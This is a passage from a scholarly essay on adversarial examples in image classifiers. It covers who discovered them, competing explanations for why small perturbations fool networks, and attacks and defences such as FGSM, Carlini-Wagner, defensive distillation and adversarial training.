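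Wojciech Zaremba then suggested a joint paper collecting intriguing properties of networks. Other contributors dropped out because they thought their findings were not interesting enough, and the paper ended up mostly about adversarial examples. If Szegedy had known this would happen, the paper would have had one or two authors and the title "Adversarial Examples".

This is a memory from years later, and Szegedy gave no dated notes or drafts to support it. Parts of it are plausible. A plan to collect unrelated findings would explain why the paper begins with the meaning of hidden units, which has little to do with the rest. The phrase "blind spots" is also still in the text. If the year is right, the first examples can't have come from the published AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Szegedy did not say in the interview which network the examples came from or how small the changes were, so it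 is unclear how much of the 2013 result already existed in 2011.

If both recollections are accurate, Szegedy noticed the effect before Biggio's group thought of attacking nonlinear classifiers, but published later than they did. That would not give him priority. Scientists normally credit the first publication, because others cannot check or use an unpublished finding. The recollections do make it more likely that the two groups worked independently. Biggio and Roli also accept this, and call it a "parallel discovery".

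The two groups found the same weakness independently. Biggio and colleagues published first and gave the more general account of an attacker, with limits on what the attacker knows and can change. But Szegedy and colleagues added three findings that were not in the 2013 evasion paper and that an experiment with PDF keywords could not have implied. They showed that the best image classifiers of the time had this weakness, that it appeared for every image they tried, and that the necessary change could be invisible.

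### Credit and awards

Szegedy and colleagues cited 13 works, none from the security literature. They could easily have missed a conference paper from three months earlier, but the work on spam filters was almost ten years old by then. A reader new to the subject would not have learned from their paper that anyone had studied attacks on classifiers before.

Others followed their lead. In May 2014, *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*, posted by mikejuk on the news site Slashdot, called one of the findings "frankly astonishing" and said that every deep network has blind spots, though the researchers had claimed this only for the networks they studied. That November, Shalizi presented the work to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, and the notes describe it as the first paper on what have come to be called adversarial examples. That is correct if it means the first paper to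 use the name. A month later, Goodfellow and colleagues opened their paper by crediting the "intriguing discovery" to Szegedy's group, which had included two of the three authors.

The best evidence of rediscovery comes from later work on adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 arXiv papers on countermeasures published within two years. One defence, distillation, hid a network's gradients from the attacker, and other researchers defeated it by computing the attack on a surrogate model with a smoother score. Biggio and colleagues had already described surrogate attacks in 2013, and had encountered networks whose scores were too flat for gradient descent. Researchers also reinvented the core of the 2013 algorithm, which takes repeated gradient steps and projects the result back into the permitted region.

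Biggio and Roli also compare adversarial training with the spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues built in 2004, but this parallel is looser. The filter mainly calculated which original messages a spammer could have altered to produce the one it received, whereas Biggio and Roli describe it as retraining on simulated attacks.

Both lines of work eventually won awards. The International Conference on Machine Learning gave its 2022 Test of Time award to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's 2012 paper on poisoning SVMs. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee called it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning and credited it with starting the thorough investigation of the problem. Because the award recognised work on poisoning, it is not evidence of who discovered evasion.

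In a talk at the conference, Biggio explained that earlier poisoning attacks had dealt with simple models, and that he and his coauthors wanted to try something closer to the state of the art. They chose SVMs partly for their popularity. Szegedy and colleagues did much the same a year later with deep networks, which were about to replace SVMs in most of computer vision, so a flaw in them mattered to far more people. This probably explains much of the difference in attention. One of the two honourable mentions in 2022 went to the paper that introduced QuocNet, the network trained on YouTube images that Szegedy and colleagues had fooled.

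Szegedy and colleagues presented their work as a poster at the 2014 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In 2024, it was the runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award, which considered papers from 2013 and 2014. The winner, Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced a widely used type of generative model. In the award announcement (ICLR, 2024), the program chairs wrote that Szegedy and colleagues had drawn attention to how vulnerable neural networks are to almost imperceptible changes, and that the idea had "helped spawn" research on both attacks and defences. The chairs noted that another group had proposed an idea similar to the winner's at about the same time, but they mentioned no parallel work for the runner-up.

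## Why small changes can fool a classifier

Neither group that found gradient attacks could fully explain them. Researchers have since proposed many explanations, some of which contradict one another.

### Rare pockets and gaps between training images

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets spread densely among ordinary images, like the rational numbers among the reals. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) illustrated this idea with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, and gets every irrational number right and every rational one wrong. A test on random real numbers would find no errors, although there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. They then asked why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy's group had suggested only that deep networks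 are nonlinear enough to make it possible.

Cosma Shalizi's seminar notes of November 2014, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, give a simpler explanation. Training rewards a network for its answers on the training images, and there are big gaps around each of these. Nothing in the procedure makes the network treat nearby images alike, so the network is "doing exactly what it's designed to do". Shalizi's slide wrongly puts the number of training images, 10 million, far below the number of input dimensions, which is only about 150,000 for a photograph of the size AlexNet takes. The gaps still exist, because the number of images needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

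An audience member, David Choi, wondered whether the problem might occur generally in very high dimensions, where most of a body's volume lies close to its surface. Shrinking a 784-dimensional shape by 1% towards its centre leaves only 0.04% of its volume. A random point in the region a classifier assigns to one class is therefore probably near the edge. But real images are not random points, and neither Choi's remark nor the gaps explain why separately trained networks make the same mistakes. Shalizi also wanted someone to try the attack on an SVM, which Biggio and colleagues had done fourteen months earlier.

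### Many small changes that add up

A month after the seminar, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, not because they are too nonlinear.

Take a linear classifier with the score g(x) = w·x + b, 784 pixels and an average weight size of 0.1. An attacker who wants to lower the score may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.05. The best strategy is to darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. All the effects then point the same way, and the score falls by

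784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92.

If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the effects would cancel. With weights of equal size, the score would typically move by √784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.14, which is 28 times less than with aligned signs. If the score started at 2, the aligned change would cut the probability of the correct class from 88% to 13%, while the random change would barely affect it. This fits the experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, in which noise had little effect.

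In general, changing n pixels by ε each can change the classifier's score by εmn, where m is the average weight size. This is about √n times the change from random signs, or 388 times for a photograph with 150,528 values. The limit on each pixel doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so a larger image gives the attacker more places to make changes that nobody can see.

### The fast gradient sign method

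If a network is nearly linear around an image, the same reasoning gives an attack on it. Let J be the loss for the correct label. For a small change η,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ.

To make the last term as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε, the attacker moves each pixel by the full ε in the direction of its slope:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ).

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It takes one pass of backpropagation and uses only the signs of the slopes. It finds the most damaging change within the limit for a two-class linear classifier, but approximates that change for a network.

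In the best-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the image network GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with 60% confidence. After a change of ε = 0.007, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Goodfellow points out in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that this change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. An attacker who could submit only ordinary image files would have needed a larger change.

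The team also attacked whole test sets, including that of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In their maxout networks, each hidden unit output the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error on altered images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
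| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (rescaled) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The changes are easy to see, although people can still read the digits. Changing every pixel by 0.25 produces about four times the distortion that L-BFGS needed for networks with two hidden layers. The fast method saves time by not searching for a small change.

This saving made adversarial training practical. The attacked images have to be new each time, because the network changes as it learns. A hundred passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images require 6 million attacks. At 1,500 gradients per attack, L-BFGS would need 9 billion extra gradients, and the fast method needs 6 million. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on the attacked image:

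½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + ε sign(∇ₓJ), y).

Adversarial training cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size did almost nothing, leaving the error at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. This is expected from the linear argument, since random changes mostly cancel. Adversarial training also lowered the larger network's error on clean digits from 1.14% to 0.78%.

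The adversarially trained network was still 81.4% confident on average in its wrong answers when an attack fooled it. The team tested it only with single-step attacks, so the 17.9% error rate is not a worst case.

### How strong the evidence for linearity is

The success of a single step is evidence that the loss doesn't curve sharply near the original image, because the gradient there would otherwise be a poor guide. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one digit image along the attack direction by varying ε. The network's scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range, not the narrow one expected if adversarial examples lay in small pockets.

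They also fed a maxout network 10,000 images of pure noise. For 98.35% of the images, it gave some digit a probability above 50%. These images are not adversarial examples, because noise has no correct digit, but they show that confident errors occur in much of the space far from the data.

Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If every network resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data, and that classifier is much the same whichever large sample it is trained on, then a change that fools one network should fool others in the same way. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Random guesses among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time. However, an RBF network, which responds strongly only near a learned centre, also agreed with the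 maxout network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" interpreted this as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too, but the models could equally agree for other reasons, such as the likeness between a 4 and a 9.

An RBF network tested by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits. They called RBF networks resistant to adversarial examples, but this one was resistant only in the sense that its average confidence fell to 1.2% on those errors, from 60.6% on clean digits. Biggio and colleagues had already evaded SVMs with RBF kernels using only a few more keywords than they needed for linear SVMs.

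Tanay and Griffin disputed the argument that small changes fool a classifier because they add up over many pixels. As the number of pixels grows, the change in the score grows in proportion, but so does the score. A shift of 3.92 in the score flips a label only if the score was below 3.92 to begin with. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear SVM on each version. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of clean digits. For both, fooling the SVM on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images had about 50 times as many pixels.

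They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. One half of each image is random noise, and the other half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the noise and weights the plain half evenly. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the plain half grey, and a person would also call that image a borderline case.

This second experiment refutes the statement by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high dimensions is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples, but not their weaker claim that linear models can have them. Whether a small change can fool a classifier depends on how large it is compared with the difference between the classes in a typical pixel that the classifier uses. A change of 0.05 is harmless if the classes differ by 1 in every such pixel, but it can be enough to make the classifier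 mistake one class for the other if they differ by only 0.05. The linear argument does not predict which case applies to a trained network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

### Boundaries that run close to the data

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part but tilt so much that it passes close to the data just outside it.

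A classifier with only two features can be accurate and still be fooled by a small change. Suppose x₁ is about 1 in the first class and about −1 in the second, while x₂ stays within 0.01 of zero in both. The sign of x₁ classifies every example correctly, and an attacker has to change an input by about 1 to reach the boundary. The sign of 0.1x₁ + x₂ is just as accurate, but an attacker can move an input from the first class to the boundary by subtracting about 0.1 from x₂. In an image with thousands of dimensions, random noise would rarely point in the one direction that changes the score.

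Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. For linear SVMs on 3s and 7s, the angle rose from about 4° at C = 0.00001 to 83° at C = 10. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. Raising C further only made the SVM overfit, and the changes needed to fool it became faint and noise-like, as they are for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin therefore suspected that overfitting also causes adversarial examples in deep networks, and that suitable regularisation might remove these examples. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, later conjectured that adversarial training works by undoing the tilt.

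The geometry is sound, but overfitting is a doubtful explanation for adversarial examples in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had averaged the predictions of twelve maxout networks, a standard way to reduce errors specific to single models, and attacks on the whole group still caused 91.1% error. It is also unclear why networks trained on different data would overfit in the same directions, which would be necessary for attacks to transfer.

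### Patterns that predict the label but that people can't see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many adversarial changes exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

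For example, suppose each of an image's 3,072 values is on average 0.02 above a midpoint in cats and 0.02 below it in dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.4. A single value barely helps to tell the animals apart, but the sum of all the values identifies the animal more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts each value by 0.03 toward the other animal, the sum gives the wrong answer about 92% of the time. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a classifier from using such a feature.

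To find out whether real networks use features like this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they picked a target class, and used gradient steps to make a small change that moved the network towards that class.
3. They labelled the altered image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat".
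4. They trained a new network on these images alone, and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
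| Altered images, target always the next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% or 11%. The last row is the strongest evidence because all the dogs in that training set have the same wrong label, so a network that learned from what people see would misclassify real dogs. A network can score well only if the tiny changes contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make the changes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5.8%.

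"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a training set built to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of images correctly when they were clean and 48.2% when they were attacked. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. The training data therefore affect how vulnerable a network is, even if the training method stays the same.

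This account explains transfer more directly than linearity does, because networks trained on the same kind of data would learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled images. Attacks made for the original network most often fooled the types that learned the most from these images. Overfitting does not easily explain this result, because quirks of one training set would not help a network classify new images.

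### The published objections

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of these researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling result. The dispute was therefore over what the result means.

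Goh (2019) suspected in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the small changes might carry faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh trained a classifier on the randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only robust linear features, and it scored 23.5% on the real test set, so some of the accuracy does come from such traces. The same method scored 6.8% on the set with the fixed shift of labels, which is worse than guessing. The objection therefore weakens the random-label result but not the fixed-shift result, which matters most. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that matches the figure for reduced ImageNet, and the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%.

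*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when no images are altered. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label its own training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the real test set. On this view, the labels pass on what the first network had learned, and the adversarial changes are unnecessary. The original team replied that passing on useful features is exactly what they had proposed. The reply is fair for the shifted labels, since there the visible content works against the correct answer. But Wallace's result shows that good accuracy after training on false labels does not by itself prove that the images contain invisible features.

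In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The method changes an image to push one network towards a wrong label while ten similar networks still classify it correctly. Both kinds of attack below change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools its own network | Fools a new network | Test accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
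|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule for this problem would withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. Once the network had fitted the wrong labels almost perfectly, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. It had still been robust after a single pass through the data. Overfitting, the cause Tanay and Griffin had proposed, did explain the vulnerability in this case.

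In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted both results and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their argument requires only that some do, because then removing every flaw in training would not be enough to make a network robust. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. This supports their link between transfer and shared features. Their account therefore covers the attacks that standard methods find, but not every adversarial example.

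### Superposition, dimension and random networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still saw no consensus on the mechanism, and looked for it in how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlaps rarely matter on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. But if a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, an attacker who activates each of the 50 by 0.1 moves the target by 0.5. Small changes to many features add up, just as small changes to 784 pixels did in the earlier argument.

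They tested the idea on small networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 hidden units. When the features were rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In one comparison, an ordinary network had about twice as much overlap between features as an adversarially trained one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also found that superposition is enough to make networks vulnerable in synthetic settings.

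Nobody can yet control superposition in a realistic image network, so the evidence from such networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of a robust image network more accurately than those of a less robust one, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They think superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. It can't be the only cause, though, because the linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues fooled have no hidden units in which features could overlap.

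Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the image space a class takes up. They adjusted random noise along the gradient until a network classified it as, say, a cat with 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of dimensions along which the results varied. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust, but even the best were far from the figure for photographs.

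A high measurement partly restates what it is meant to explain, which is that the network is easy to fool. Random noise itself varies in every dimension, so if a small step from any noise image is enough to reach "cat", the end points will vary almost as widely as the starting points. The team's simplified model also fails to explain why such small changes are enough. In that model, a random image is about 7 units from a class that fills the whole space, while the usual attack limit on CIFAR-10 allows a change of at most 1.7. The account also does not explain why training produces such large regions.

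Theorists have meanwhile returned to Choi's question. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns untrained networks with random weights. An isoperimetric inequality sets a minimum surface area for a region of a given size, and in high dimensions it can imply that most points lie near a boundary. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that small changes to the input can fool most networks of this type. Since a random network has learned nothing from data, adversarial examples can exist without overfitting or learned patterns. But high dimension alone can't explain why adversarial training helps, or why a network can learn to recognise real dogs from altered pictures of other animals.

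## Attacks and defences at test time after L-BFGS

The L-BFGS method was slow and often changed an image more than necessary. Later attacks replaced it part by part. The fast gradient sign method gave up the aim of finding the smallest change, but two other attacks kept it and found smaller changes than L-BFGS had.

### Treating the network as linear, again and again

With a linear classifier and two classes, nobody has to search for the smallest change. The boundary of g(x) = w·x + b is flat, and the shortest way to it runs along w:

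r = −g(x) w / ‖w‖².

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard applied this formula to deep networks. Their attack treats the network as linear around the current image, with the gradient of the score in place of w, and moves the image to where the boundary would be. If the label hasn't changed, it computes a new gradient there and repeats. At the end it lengthens the whole change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. With more than two labels, it estimates the distance to each label's boundary and moves towards the nearest one.

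In the earlier one-pixel example, the pixel starts at 0.3 and the label flips at 0.5. The score that determines the target probability is 4x − 2, which is linear, so a single step of 0.8/4 = 0.2 reaches the boundary exactly. If the score were 4x² − 1, the boundary would still be at 0.5, but the first step would be 0.64/2.4 ≈ 0.27. That step would flip the label, so the attack would stop without searching for a smaller change, even though this one is a third larger than necessary.

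On real networks, the attack usually stopped after fewer than three rounds. For one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while the L-BFGS method took more than 50. The average change was 2.3% of the image's length as a vector, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for the fast gradient sign method.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained networks further on attacked images. One network's error on clean images rose from 11.5% to 21.2% after training on images from the fast gradient sign method, but fell to 11.2% with images from DeepFool. They blamed the rise on the fast gradient sign method's oversized changes, which can make a 1 look like a 7. Measuring robustness with the fast gradient sign method also exaggerated the gain from training.

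### A loss that stops at the boundary

Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem of 2014, the smallest change that produces a chosen label l, and rebuilt the way of solving it. Let Zᵢ be the network's score for label i before the softmax, called a logit. The two objectives are:

**2014:** minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

In 2016, "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" introduced an attack that minimises ‖r‖² + c · max(0, M − Z_l), where r is the perturbation added to the image x, Z_l is the logit of the target label l, M is the highest logit among the other labels, and c is a constant that weights the second term. That term falls to zero once the target label's logit is at least as high as every other. The attack optimises over a new variable w, with x + r = ½(tanh(w) + 1), which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

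The new loss is how far the target label's score falls below the highest score, and it is zero once the two are equal. Larger changes to the input can still lower cross-entropy after that point.

In the one-pixel example, the target trails by 0.8 − 4r, so the attacker minimises r² + c · max(0, 0.8 − 4r). If c is below 0.1, the solution is r = 2c, which falls short of the boundary. For every c from 0.1 upwards, the solution is r = 0.2, the smallest change that works, whereas cross-entropy gave that answer only at c = 2.

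In practice, attacks on MNIST with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded. Those with c above 1 always did, but they changed the image more than necessary because a high c makes the optimiser take the steepest route towards the target label. Carlini and Wagner therefore still searched for the lowest c that worked.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 digits. With random target labels and the tanh formula, cross-entropy and the new loss both always succeeded, but the average change was 4.35 for cross-entropy and 3.47 for the new loss. A loss based on the target's probability succeeded only 55% of the time. Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results to the slope of the loss, which they measured as about 500,000 times steeper at the adversarial example than at the original image, so a c high enough to start the search is far too high later. This explanation is convincing for losses that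 use the probability itself. It fits cross-entropy less well, because −ln p is steep where p is small, and overshooting the boundary seems a likelier cause in that case.

The other two replacements mattered less. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the formula for x + r keeps every pixel between black and white whatever value w takes, so the attacker can use an optimiser that doesn't enforce limits on pixel values. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, which adapts the step length for each variable. Plain gradient descent found equally small changes but took longer. With the new loss, L-BFGS also worked on networks where it had previously failed.

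They did not run the original method for comparison, but they ran DeepFool, which had already slightly outperformed it. Because DeepFool accepts any wrong label, they targeted every wrong label (or a sample of 100 for ImageNet) and kept the smallest change.

| Data | DeepFool, average length of change | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 |

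The attack typically took 10 to 100 times longer to compute than earlier ones, although no image took more than a few minutes.

Carlini and Wagner also let the attacker require a more confident error. Replacing the 0 in the loss with −κ makes the search continue until the target label leads by κ. Biggio's group had always wanted something similar, a confident error instead of the nearest one, and the option soon proved useful against a defence.

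### How defensive distillation hid the gradients

Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by making both networks the same size. They changed the softmax to include a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T).

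A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the original labels, at the same temperature.
4. Put the second network into use with T = 1.

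Defensive distillation was meant to make a network smoother by training it on graded answers, so that small changes to an image would have less effect. It reduced one attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues attributed this to gradients that had shrunk by a factor of up to 10³⁰. The following year, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

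A simpler explanation for the tiny gradients is that a network that divides its logits by 100 during training has to make them about 100 times larger to be as confident as an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. If there are two labels and the correct one leads by 500, the other has a probability of 0.7% at the training temperature, T = 100. At test time, when T = 1, its probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The slope of the probability is p(1 − p), so it also rounds to zero, and an attack that relies on it cannot start. The same p(1 − p) factor had stopped gradient descent against neural networks in the PDF experiment of 2013.

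Dividing all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the switch back to T = 1 can't move the decision boundary, and an attacker who works with the logits directly can ignore it. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image. The average change it needed for a random target label rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call this almost no added value, which understates the increase on CIFAR-10, but a change of 0.60 still amounts to only about 0.01 per pixel value.

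They then repeated the defence on MNIST at temperatures from 1 to 100. In the original tests, the attack success rate had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. With the new attack, temperature had no visible effect on how much an image had to be changed to be misclassified, so distillation had made the old attacks fail without making the digits harder to attack.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network by transfer, making adversarial examples on an undefended network and trying them on the distilled one. With κ = 40, nearly all of them fooled it, whereas κ = 20 had been enough between two ordinary networks. Dividing the logits by T again should have made the fast gradient sign method work, but it didn't, and they could not explain why.

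### Gradient masking and the audit of 2018

A defence masks its gradients if following them doesn't lead to adversarial examples, even though such examples exist nearby. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists distillation as one such defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with perfect knowledge, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had set on the attacker.

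The gradients failed for different reasons, and each had a remedy:

| Defence | Why its gradients were useless | How the attackers got round it | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns each pixel into a row of zeros and ones, so it has no slope | Use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient | 80% | 30% |
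| Random resizing and padding | The gradient differs on every run | Average over many runs | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Repairs the image with a second, very deep computation | Approximate the gradient of the repair step | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept about 50% accuracy at the same limit, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool. The encoding's designers had trained the network on attacks that were too weak.

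Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that a defender can check for. Small repeated steps should work at least as well as one large step, and an attacker who can see the model should do at least as well as one who can't. An attacker with no limit on the change should always succeed. Thermometer encoding failed the second check in its designers' own tests, where images made on another network lowered accuracy to 67% and a direct attack lowered it only to 80%.

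Defences of this kind still appear. One from 2024 combined a network's internal predictions on several noisy, rescaled copies of each image. It kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a widely used set of four standard attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues reduced this to 11% with known techniques in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). The largest drop came from computing the attack on a version of the model that took a plain average of the internal predictions.

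Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of that evaluation had a bug that allowed changes to the images up to ten times too large, and the defence's designer found it. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

### Training against the worst permitted change

The two defences that survived the 2018 audit without a lower score both used adversarial training. The stronger came from Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal of training as a contest between two optimisers:

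minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Here θ stands for the network's weights. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the most harmful change δ within the limit ε. In the outer problem, the defender chooses weights that keep the loss low even after that change.

For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the inner problem has an exact answer, because the worst change lowers y g(x) by ε Σ|wᵢ|. The defender therefore minimises

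max(0, 1 − y g(x) + ε Σ|wᵢ|).

In the earlier example with 784 weights averaging 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the extra term is 3.92, so an input has to clear the boundary by 4.92 instead of 1 before its loss is zero. Globerson and Roweis had used the same kind of formula in 2006 against an opponent who deletes features.

Deep networks have no such formula, so Madry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, the same kind of search as in the 2013 evasion attack. With ten steps per image, each weight update requires ten extra gradients, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

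The method doesn't guarantee that the finished network is robust, because gradient steps may miss the most harmful change. The case for using it is that it has withstood later attacks. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 and couldn't refute the original claims. Today's standard attacks reduce accuracy to 44%.

It has other drawbacks besides computing time. A network protected against changes with a per-pixel limit is only partly protected against changes measured in other ways. Long training can also reduce accuracy on attacked test images, which, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), peaks soon after the first reduction in the learning rate and then falls significantly.

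### Guarantees from random noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no alteration within some limit can change the label the network gives an image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a verifier can prove this. Accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy, so a network's true robustness lies between the two figures.

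Randomised smoothing works with networks too large for most verifiers. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far this vote can be trusted. If the winning label has a probability p above one half under the noise, no change with a Euclidean length below

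R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

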